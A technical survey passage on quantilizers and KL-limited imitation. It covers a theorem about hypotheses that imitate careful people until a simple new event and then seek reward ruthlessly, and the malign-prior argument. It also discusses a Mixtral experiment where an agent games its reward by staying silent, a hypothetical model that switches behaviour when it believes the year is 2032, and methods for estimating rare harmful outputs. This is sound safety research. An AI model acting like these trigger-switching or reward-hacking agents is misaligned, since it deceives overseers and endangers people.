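Theorem 1 is about how much weight the imitator leaves on nearly optimal behaviour. It uses an event $E$, which is a set of histories. The event happens when the history so far belongs to the set, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. In one of the paper's examples, the event is that the agent's next action will probably result in an email being sent to the White House. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that decides whether a given history belongs to $E$.

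Let $U$ be a utility function that gives every complete history a value between 0 and 1, and let $V^*$ be the highest expected utility the agent can still achieve, with $\xi$ also predicting its observations. Choose any target $v$ below $V^*$. If $E$ happens for the first time after a history $h$, then some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \text{ bits}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

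where $\xi(h)$ is the probability that $\xi$ gave to the history and $d$ is a constant. This limit covers the whole of the agent's remaining life, not each step, and it contains no term for how safe the people were.

The proof gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a twin. The twin's program runs $\nu$ until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy $\pi^*$ with an expected utility above $v$ and follows it from then on. This program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the code for $\nu$, so the twin's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.

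Until $E$ happens, the twin and the original give the same probability to everything, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factors and the ratio between them never changes. The weights of the originals add up to 1, because the originals are all the hypotheses there are, and the twins among them therefore have a total weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Once $E$ has happened, every twin predicts $\pi^*$. So for every sequence $a$ of later actions, whatever the agent observes,

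$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)$$

The log ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\xi$ is at most $\Delta$ for each sequence, hence also on average.

Suppose that $\Delta$ is 150 bits and that an accurate model of a careful person has 90% of the weight. Its twin is an equally accurate model of someone who is careful until the clock reaches a certain number and then pursues reward by any means available. However implausible it seems, the twin keeps at least $0.9 \times 2^{-150}$ of the weight, because it fits the data just as well and is penalised only for its length.

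The theorem in the 2024 version of the paper divides $\Delta$ by $\log 2$. With natural logarithms, this gives a bound of about $1.44\,\Delta$ nats. The last inequality of the proof gives a bound of $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, so the printed bound is correct but about twice as loose as it needs to be.

### The size of each term

The utility term $K(U)$ can be very small. If utility is the sum of the rewards the agent receives, one line of code defines it. The search bound for a single best action was weak because $U$ had to include a model of the world. Here the twin reads the whole history and uses $\xi$ to predict what will happen next, so it can learn the model instead of containing it. The code for this is part of $d$, which doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent has been running.

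The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ counts the bits needed to specify when the search stops. A program can approximate a policy's expected utility from below, but it can't determine how close its current estimate is to the true value, so it needs a target. It can't calculate $\xi(h)$ exactly either, so the target has to include $\xi(h)$ as a factor. Since $v$ can be any number below $V^*$, one can choose it so that the product has a short description. If $\xi(h)$ is about $2^{-j}$, specifying a product within 0.1% of the best possible takes about 11 bits for its binary digits, at most about $2\log_2 j$ bits for their position, and a constant. For a history that compresses to a trillion bits, the total is about 90 bits.

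The number of steps for which people were in charge, $k$, does not appear in $\Delta$. When an event happens while people are acting, the data rule out the twins built on that event, because those twins predicted ruthless behaviour that did not occur. The data do not count against twins built on events that have not happened yet. More data therefore helps by covering more of the simple events, so that the simplest new one takes longer to describe. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* suggests comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in the last month with the simplest such thing in your second month of life.

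The paper treats this as the only effect of more data, but the history also enters through $\xi(h)$. By the estimate above, a record a thousand times as long adds at most about 20 bits there. That could lower the guaranteed weight of the twins by a factor of up to a million, which would make the quantilizer safer, but not by much for so much extra data.

By Proposition 2, the event term, which is the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come, grows more slowly over time than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "$T$ steps have passed", which happens once and takes about $K(T)$ bits to describe. However large $t$ is, some larger numbers, such as towers of exponents, have very short descriptions. Alexander Zvonkin and Levin showed in 1970 that the complexity of the simplest number above $t$ grows this slowly.

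An agent whose life is too short to reach a tower of exponents can still reach times that are simple to describe. There is always a power of two between $t$ and $2t$, and describing $2^i$ takes at most about $2\log_2 i$ bits plus a constant. This is about 10 bits plus the constant after a billion steps, and about 11 plus the constant after a trillion. New events also come from sources other than the clock. For example, developers of self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

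The agent can also plan for such an event. A policy that imitates people until $E$ happens and then switches to $\pi^*$ does not diverge from $\xi$ before the switch, so it can use its entire divergence limit afterwards. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, guarantee that a different agent does not trigger a simple event before a human mentor has done so.

### From a divergence limit to a quantile

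Theorem 1 concerns agents with a limited KL divergence, and the translation to quantilizers that follows is a derivation from its proof. A $q$-quantilizer never raises an action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

A $2^{-n}$-quantilizer therefore always respects a limit of $n$ bits. An agent can respect that limit without being such a quantilizer, because the KL divergence is an average and can stay low even if the agent has a small chance of doing something extremely improbable under the base distribution. If a catastrophic action has a base weight of $2^{-100}$, an agent with a limit of one bit can choose it about 1.1% of the time while otherwise behaving like the base. A 0.5-quantilizer, whose divergence is also at most one bit, chooses it with a probability of at most $2^{-99}$. Quantilizing is thus a much stricter constraint,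 and the theorem as stated does not rule out that quantilizers avoid the problem.

The proof closes off this possibility, because its inequality holds for every sequence of actions and not only on average. Think of the base as a lottery over complete policies. One draws a hypothesis according to the current weights, settles its random choices in advance, and follows the result for the rest of the agent's life, which produces the same behaviour as $\xi$. The search can always return a deterministic policy, so the lottery yields $\pi^*$ with a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. Now assume that every policy with an expected utility above $v$ is catastrophic. These policies rank above all others, and they have a total weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$, hence

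$$Q(C) \ge \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2^{-\Delta}}{q}\right)$$

As an example, suppose the utility function takes 10 bits, the event 10, the target 90 and the constant 40, so $\Delta = 150$. Only the 90 comes from a calculation, and the other figures are invented. The table compares a quantilizer based on $\xi$ with one based on the people themselves, who would never cause the catastrophe.

| $q$ | Risk with $\xi$ as the base, at least | Risk with the people as the base |
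|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-140}$, about $10^{-42}$ | 0 |
| $2^{-55}$ | $2^{-95}$, about $3 \times 10^{-29}$ | 0 |
| $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand | 0 |
| $2^{-150}$ | 1 | 0 |

The first row corresponds roughly to picking the best of a thousand things a person might do, and the guaranteed risk is negligible. Learning from people therefore helps, because a quantilizer can be useful at a much larger $q$ than it would need with $m$. The guaranteed risk is also harmless in the second row, which is about the limit for a year of fast sampling. But these figures are only lower bounds, and the true weight of the catastrophic policies may be much higher.

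The problem arises with tasks that people can't do, because good solutions to them may have less weight than the $2^{-150}$ that the twins have however hard the task is. If so, no choice of $q$ makes a success more likely than a catastrophe. Twins that also satisfy a safety condition would be what the designer wants, but the bits needed to state the condition lower their guaranteed weight, as they do for a search program.

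For an agent with a KL limit, the total over its whole life matters. An average limit of 0.01 bits per step allows 150 bits over 15,000 steps, and an agent that can carry over unused bits could use all 150 at once.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outcomes. An agent within 1% of a perfectly safe person by this measure can still put a 1% probability on something the person would never do. Cohen and his co-authors prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected utility become more likely, even if the base copies the person perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that are impossible under the base.

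### What the result assumes

Theorem 1 concerns expected utility, not harm. That near-maximal utility leads to catastrophe is a separate assumption, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* supports with earlier work. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an agent must gain extensive control over anything that threatens it, including people, to make maximal long-term reward nearly certain. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, maximizing only some of the things people care about can do unlimited damage to the rest.

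These arguments are plausible for an agent that collects reward in the real world for as long as it can, but they are much weaker for a bounded task. If careful, ordinary work already earns nearly the maximum, the policies above $v$ include harmless ones, and the risk depends on how the weight is divided between harmless and harmful policies. The designer can help by capping the utility function. Capping only the reward at each step may not be enough, because the agent could still gain by preventing anyone from interrupting the reward.

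Another limitation is that no computer can run $\xi$. No real machine could run the twins either, since each searches through policies using a universal predictor as its model of the world. A practical imitator considers only programs that run quickly, so it would contain only cruder twins, if any. It might also discard hypotheses whose weight is below some threshold. A threshold of $2^{-100}$ would remove every twin in the numerical case, but it could also remove the correct hypothesis about the people, whose starting weight could be far lower.

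The paper acknowledges that this kind of induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but defends it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. It argues that a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. This is a reasonable warning but not a proof about any existing system, so the paper also reports an experiment with a language model. Its theoretical remedy is an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

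The theorem also doesn't show whether limits below $\Delta$ are safe. It guarantees a nearly optimal policy within $\Delta$ bits, but a shorter route may exist that the proof doesn't use.

### Programs that contain agents

The twins have almost no weight by themselves, so they become dangerous only when an agent searches for high utility. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a separate argument that some short programs simulate whole universes, and that intelligent beings could evolve in those universes and deliberately influence what the universal prior predicts. If he is right, the imitator's own predictions are dangerous.

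Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program that does this simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates our universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. The second program may well be shorter, because a universe, unlike a person, can start from simple conditions, and running time doesn't count against it. But its instructions for finding one person's keyboard are long. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the person types and write it where the program reads its output.

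Such inhabitants would have a motive if they cared about what happens in other universes. They could predict the person correctly for years, gaining weight with each correct prediction, and then give a false prediction at an important moment. If a quantilizer's base depended on these predictions, the base itself could give the catastrophic action a large weight, and even $q = 1$, which is plain imitation, would be unsafe.

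The inhabitants also have an advantage over a straightforward simulation of physics, because they only need to predict well in the places they want to influence. Xu guesses that they might concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one decision in a thousand. This would increase the weight of their predictions there by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits.

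Xu estimates that a 16-byte program might be enough to hold the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by a simple fixed rule), a starting pattern and an instruction for reading the output. He thinks a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is reasonable. This estimate is the least secure part of the argument because it assumes that an 8-by-8 block of cells can be enough to start the evolution of intelligent life, which nobody has shown. However, the program for the universe only has to be shorter than the programs for other hypotheses that predict equally well.

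The twins need up to $\Delta$ extra bits to switch from honest prediction to harm. One objection is that any program that makes this switch must also be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the inhabitants' program contains no instruction to switch, because it needs only the laws of their universe and the inhabitants decide to switch because of what they want.

Civilizations that want different things may not cancel out each other's influence, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, and a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any one decision. The amount of computation needed for the simulations might also deter the inhabitants, but Xu thinks a civilization with a great deal of computing power might still consider them worthwhile, since it can influence many universes with much the same work.

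Cohen raised a more technical difficulty in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Beings inside a program can study their own physics, but they can't observe which part of it the program prints. In his example, a machine has 80 instructions that could produce output, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives $3^{80}$ possibilities (about 127 bits), which no experiment from inside can tell apart. Cohen doubts that sensible beings would spend effort on a guess so unlikely to be right.

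Christiano answered that this difficulty is worse for the honest hypothesis. The place where a camera on Earth records its data has nothing to do with how the underlying program works, so a rule that reads off exactly those data must be complicated. A civilization can look for places that a simple rule would read, and can write to many of them at once. If it made the attempt with a probability of only 1%, the penalty would be about 7 bits. The two did not agree on how many bits each side saves, and no one has a way to measure this.

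The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They therefore can't reason well about that prior, even though they could influence it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but the approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow. The approximation would then give these beings no weight, so they couldn't influence it.

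A commenter replied that one can influence a process without simulating it, much as one of ten expert advisers can guess how a government will decide whom to trust. The objection is strongest against real imitators, which do have time limits. It is weaker against $\xi$ itself, because beings could still gain from a rough understanding of how someone would use it.

Some people doubt that any of this counts as an attack. If the best available prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps we should believe we are in one. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as its author's earlier view, since partly given up. A commenter on the post points out that an agent that suspects its own beliefs are hostile can't simply decide to act independently of them. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David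 Matolcsi argued that a more general form of the argument works without the universal prior. If so, switching to another prior may not remove the problem.

The effect of the malign hypotheses on a quantilizer depends on the ratio of their total weight to the weight of the correct hypothesis. If the ratio is $2^{-40}$, they can add at most about one in a trillion to $\gamma(C)$. If it is 1, they can add up to a half, and if it is much larger than 1, they largely determine the base distribution.

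In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the imitator that asks for help, Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, thought that a better prior could keep the ratio manageable, unless the laws of our universe are much easier to describe inside a malign hypothesis than outside it. Christiano was sceptical, because the designer would have to get nearly every detail of the prior right, and the inhabitants of a simulated universe could exploit any mistake.

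## Evidence from language models

Nobody can run the Bayesian imitator $\xi$, but language models are a rough substitute. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote, so it is also an imitator, and anyone with the model can look up the probability it gives to a continuation. If the theory also applies to language models, such a model should give noticeable probability to simple behaviour that people hardly ever show, and an agent that seeks reward while staying close to the model should find that behaviour.

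### An agent that learns to stay silent

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell tested this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which has only learned to predict text. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral writes the student's replies. A smaller model, DistilBERT, rates how positive each reply sounds from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the rating as its reward. The conversation stops at 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the base policy, so there is a limit on how far the agent may depart from what Mixtral predicts the teacher would write.

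Earlier work on language models penalizes the agent for divergence at every token. The researchers found that an agent ignored a light penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy, and that a heavy penalty stopped it from learning at all. They instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and its network set how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. Four training runs had a budget of 10 nats (about 14 bits) and three had 20 nats (about 29 bits). The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

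The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turns are empty, the student's replies become empty too, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many fit in a conversation, and the agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Ten nats were not enough for the 10-nat agents to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but they used almost all of them to move in that direction, with moderate success.

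The agent incurs most of the penalty in the first few turns. Once the transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further penalty. The twins in the proof of Theorem 1 work in the same way, with a single penalty for switching to a simple policy.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the first-named teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

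| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

More optimization made the teacher both worse and simpler. The researchers also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, when silence uses almost none of the budget.

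### From Mixtral to the people it imitates

These results show that an agent can become silent while staying close to Mixtral. The theory also requires Mixtral to give silence a higher probability than people do, and Cohen and his co-authors argue that it does. If an agent always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of its base, the base must give that behaviour a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from real people.

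The argument is plausible, but nobody has checked it against Mixtral's training text, which may include templates and badly formatted transcripts where empty turns could be more common than in real lessons. The 10-nat agents were also silent only part of the time, which greatly weakens the bound. An agent that is silent in half its conversations can stay within 10 nats even if its base gives silence a probability of only one in 2 billion. The 20-nat agents were more consistently silent, but human text could well contain silent teachers at a rate of one in $e^{20}$, or about one in 485 million.

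The experiment also does not test the part of the theory about optimal behaviour. In Theorem 1, near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify this step, and that their base model and training were too weak to test the theory directly. The resulting model was a bad teacher, but its behaviour was far from catastrophic.

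None of the agents was a quantilizer. A quantilizer with $q = e^{-10}$ would draw whole conversations from Mixtral and pick one at random from the top 1 in 22,000 by reward. Any quantilizer is more tightly constrained than an agent with the matching KL budget, which here is 10 nats. If Mixtral gave silence a probability of one in 2 billion, this quantilizer would be silent in at most about one in 90,000 conversations, while an agent with a 10-nat budget could be silent in half of them. A direct test would be to sample 22 million conversations from Mixtral and count the silent teachers among the thousand with the highest reward.

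The experiment's practical relevance depends partly on how developers train their models. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper both state that all leading language models undergo reinforcement learning with a KL limit of this kind. Their statement is not good evidence about the models of late 2026, whose developers may use a weaker limit or none. If a model is trained without a limit, the flaws of KL limits matter less than the fact that nothing in its training keeps it close to human behaviour.

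### Simplicity bias in trained networks

Silence is only one behaviour of one model. To treat a trained network as a universal distribution, we would need evidence across many behaviours that the probability of a behaviour $x$ falls roughly as $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is its description length.

There is fairly good evidence for a weaker claim, that neural networks tend to prefer simple patterns. Mingard and co-authors state it in the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). Micah Goldblum and colleagues found in 2023 that language models favour sequences of low complexity even before training, when their weights are random. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes a training objective that explicitly rewards short descriptions, lists half a dozen studies of this built-in bias but also cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues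 for its absence.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) tests the preference for simplicity when several explanations fit the same data. If each symbol in a sequence depends only on the one before it, a rule that uses the previous three symbols can fit the sequence just as well but is needlessly complicated. The study's models were transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and they mostly used the simplest sufficient rule. When one earlier symbol mattered, their predictions were closest to the statistics of pairs of symbols, and when two mattered, to the statistics of triples. Some smaller models failed to learn the longer rules, and predictions were worse when the model had seen very little of the sequence.

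The most relevant tests for a quantilizer use situations unlike the training data, because there an imitator has to rely on its own bias. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on strings that obey two rules, then gave them prompts that already broke one of the rules. In one case, every training string had equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. No continuation of the prompt "bbaab" can satisfy the rule about order, but adding an "a" makes the numbers equal. The training data doesn't determine how to continue such a prompt. A predictor with a universal prior would follow the simplest theory that fits the data, and the researchers suggest that this can make it rational to keep the unbroken rule.

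Transformers followed the unbroken rule well in most of the languages tested, but did badly on the simplest type. One language of this type required an even number of a's, and transformers satisfied that rule in 44.5% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, with very large differences between training runs. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, satisfied it in 86.2%. A program that checks whether a number is even is very short, so what is simple for a transformer can differ greatly from what is simple for a universal machine.

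The invariance theorem doesn't bound this difference, because it applies to machines that can run any program, and a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. That limit probably makes a trained network a safer base than $m$ in one respect. The search programs that gave dangerous actions short descriptions may need $2^{1000}$ steps, and no network could do that many in a single prediction.

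Training might still push networks towards short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a proof that choosing the network with the smallest weights strongly favours algorithmic simplicity. This is relevant to practice because developers often penalize large weights, but ordinary training may not find the smallest weights that fit the data.

Another approach is to train networks on the output of a universal machine. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024, and transformers predicted the data better than the other networks they tried. The transformers did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length, which later work attributes to how they encode position. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to approximate universal prediction when trained on a universal machine's output, but there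 is much less reason to expect this of a model trained on human text.

Wan and Mei make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Solomonoff induction is prediction with the universal prior. They found that a model improves more from training on examples it had predicted badly than on examples it had predicted well. This fits a Bayesian account, but most learning methods would show the same pattern because badly predicted examples leave more room for improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls the comparison a useful starting point, but stresses that no general mathematical equivalence exists and that the convergence results for universal prediction don't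 automatically apply to transformers.

These studies make it reasonable to expect that a language model gives simple, untypical behaviour more weight than people do, but they don't support using $2^{-K(x)}$ to calculate that weight. The Mixtral result doesn't determine the weight either. The switch to silence took at most about 29 bits, but the length of an instruction to leave every turn empty depends on the choice of machine. A designer who wants to know $\gamma(C)$ for a language model therefore has to measure it.

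### Measuring rare outputs

A designer can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by sampling from the model and counting the catastrophes. If $n$ samples contain none, the designer can be 95% confident that the probability is below about $3/n$. In the earlier example, the designer needed $\gamma(C)$ to be at most $10^{-11}$ for $q = 0.01$. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about 300 billion samples with no catastrophes.

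Repeated sampling reveals a lot about ordinary language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models that their developers had trained to refuse them. It compared each model's most likely answer to a request with 10,000 random answers to the same request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
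|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. With this many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests through errors alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But a harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 is still far too likely for the base of a quantilizer. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer could give that answer once in 100 choices if it ranked highest.

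Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. For example, if the original model gives a certain answer with probability one in 100,000 and the altered one with probability one in ten, each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of an event. In 500 samples from the altered model, the answer appears about 50 times, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100,000, whereas 500 samples from the original would probably not contain it. On the models in the table, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

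The correction is unbiased, but a limited sample may miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces, and then the estimate will usually be too low. This is a serious weakness for a designer who worries about catastrophes nobody has thought of. Each estimate also applies to only one request, and the researchers found that an innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

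One can estimate the risk from untested requests by extrapolating from the riskiest ones in a small test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It successfully predicts how often some behaviours that never appeared in the test set occur. The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A log-normal curve underestimated the extremes somewhat, and so badly underestimated how often the behaviours occur.

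The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied much smaller probabilities in much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often random input makes a model choose a particular token, such as "tree", as its most likely output. The token stands in for a catastrophe. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton measured the tokens' probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs, and selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually miss the token.

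Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find one. It splits the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The importance sampling methods gave the best estimates, the decomposition came next, and a simple method that fits a bell curve did little better than a constant guess.

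The raw estimates were less reliable than this ranking suggests. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a designer would not know in practice. Without the adjustment, the decomposition avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

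Parulekar and Liu add a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts from typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats. Thirty stages that each keep half of the states correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. This method had less bias than the decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. It scored better than the decomposition on most comparisons that treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but worse when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. Underestimating $\gamma(C)$ is the dangerous error, so a designer might prefer the decomposition, which tends to overestimate but does not guarantee an upper limit.

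In the October talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained why ARC still hopes for methods that don't search for inputs. He imagined a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. This model closely resembles one of the twins in Theorem 1. To trigger the switch, a tester would have to convince the model that the year is 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in faked news articles. In an even harder case from cryptography, finding an input that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy. A method that examines the model's internal structure might find the branch for 2032 without triggering it.

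Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made this work for a much simpler kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any samples. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. These networks are untrained and have random weights, which makes them far easier to analyse than a language model.

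In a trained model, the calculation must account for any structure that training has created. Hilton conjectures that for any quantity that sampling can estimate, some calculation from the model's structure can do at least as well. He adds that the calculation may need a hint about where the relevant structure is, for example if someone has hidden a trigger in the model. ARC has not yet shown that this works for realistic transformers. Also, the lowest probability in its language model experiments is $10^{-9}$, a hundred times the value that the designer with $q = 0.01$ can accept.

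## Changes to the base distribution that lower the risk

A designer who can't measure $\gamma(C)$ down to $10^{-11}$ may still be able to choose a base distribution that keeps it low. The smallest change is to define the universal distribution with a different machine.

### A different universal machine

A designer who has a list of catastrophic actions can modify the universal machine so that it prints a listed action only if the next 50 bits of its input are all zeros, and otherwise runs every program as before. The new machine is still universal, and the weight of every listed action is divided by $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$), but a catastrophic action that nobody thought to list keeps its old weight. The penalty is also a fixed number of bits, so when harm has no upper limit, its expected value stays infinite.

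The designer could instead favour actions known to be harmless. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing a universal prior with another distribution that an algorithm can approximate from below gives a universal prior again. Their lemma is about priors over environments, but the same arithmetic works for actions. If $\rho$ is a computable distribution over harmless actions, the new base is

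$$m' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\, m$$

With $\varepsilon = 2^{-30}$, the weight of a catastrophic set falls from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-130}$. But the weight of any good solution that $\rho$ leaves out falls by the same factor, so the quantilizer needs a $q$ smaller by that factor to find it, and the risk returns to its original level. The mixture helps only with solutions that $\rho$ already covers, and the designer could find those using $\rho$ alone.

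A small change of machine can drastically change an agent's behavior. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" universal prior, under which departing from $\pi$ very probably means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\pi$ is "do nothing" and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the machine that defines this prior needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the ordinary machine can simulate it with little more than a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. A rule that admits only machines with short translations between them would therefore admit this one.

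Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of universal machine, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when predicting a computable sequence. There is also no neutral machine to use by default. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one in 2010. He let universal machines simulate each other at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

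### Charging for running time

The universal distribution ignores how long a program runs, which is why a search through $2^{1000}$ actions can count as a short description. Levin's measure $Kt$ adds the logarithm of the running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\bigl(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\bigr)$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this into a distribution by dividing each program's contribution by its running time:

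$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p)}$$

Jürgen Schmidhuber's older speed prior, from 2002, is the same up to a constant factor except that it has $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$.

The table compares four programs that each print a 1,000-bit action. Apart from the copying program, the lengths are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Contribution under $m$ | Contribution under $S_{Kt}$ |
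|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries all $2^{1000}$ actions and prints the best | 100 | $2^{1000}$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-1100}$ |
| Copies the action bit by bit | 1,020 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{-1020}$ | $2^{-1030}$ |
| Finds a very good action with a clever search | 300 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{-300}$ | $2^{-340}$ |
| Prints keystrokes that start a program elsewhere | 250 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{-250}$ | $2^{-260}$ |

Exhaustive search now contributes less than copying. Unless a faster program finds the best action, that action has about the same weight as a typical string of its length. However, the clever search loses only 40 bits, and a capable agent is likely to face problems with enough structure to allow such a search.

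The program in the last row loses only 10 bits because the penalty on running time, like a time limit on sampling, doesn't count what the other computer does later. A designer could try to penalize that time too, but would have to predict how much computation each action sets off. The penalty would also affect many useful actions, since they often start long computations too.

Penalizing computation time also does little to lower the probability of simple repetitive actions. The 86,400 zeros that keep the cooling valve closed take at least 86,400 steps to print, which adds about 16 bits to a 10-bit description. But every other string of that length takes at least as many steps, so the penalty cancels when the designer restricts the base distribution to such strings and rescales it. The dangerous action's probability then returns to about one in a thousand.

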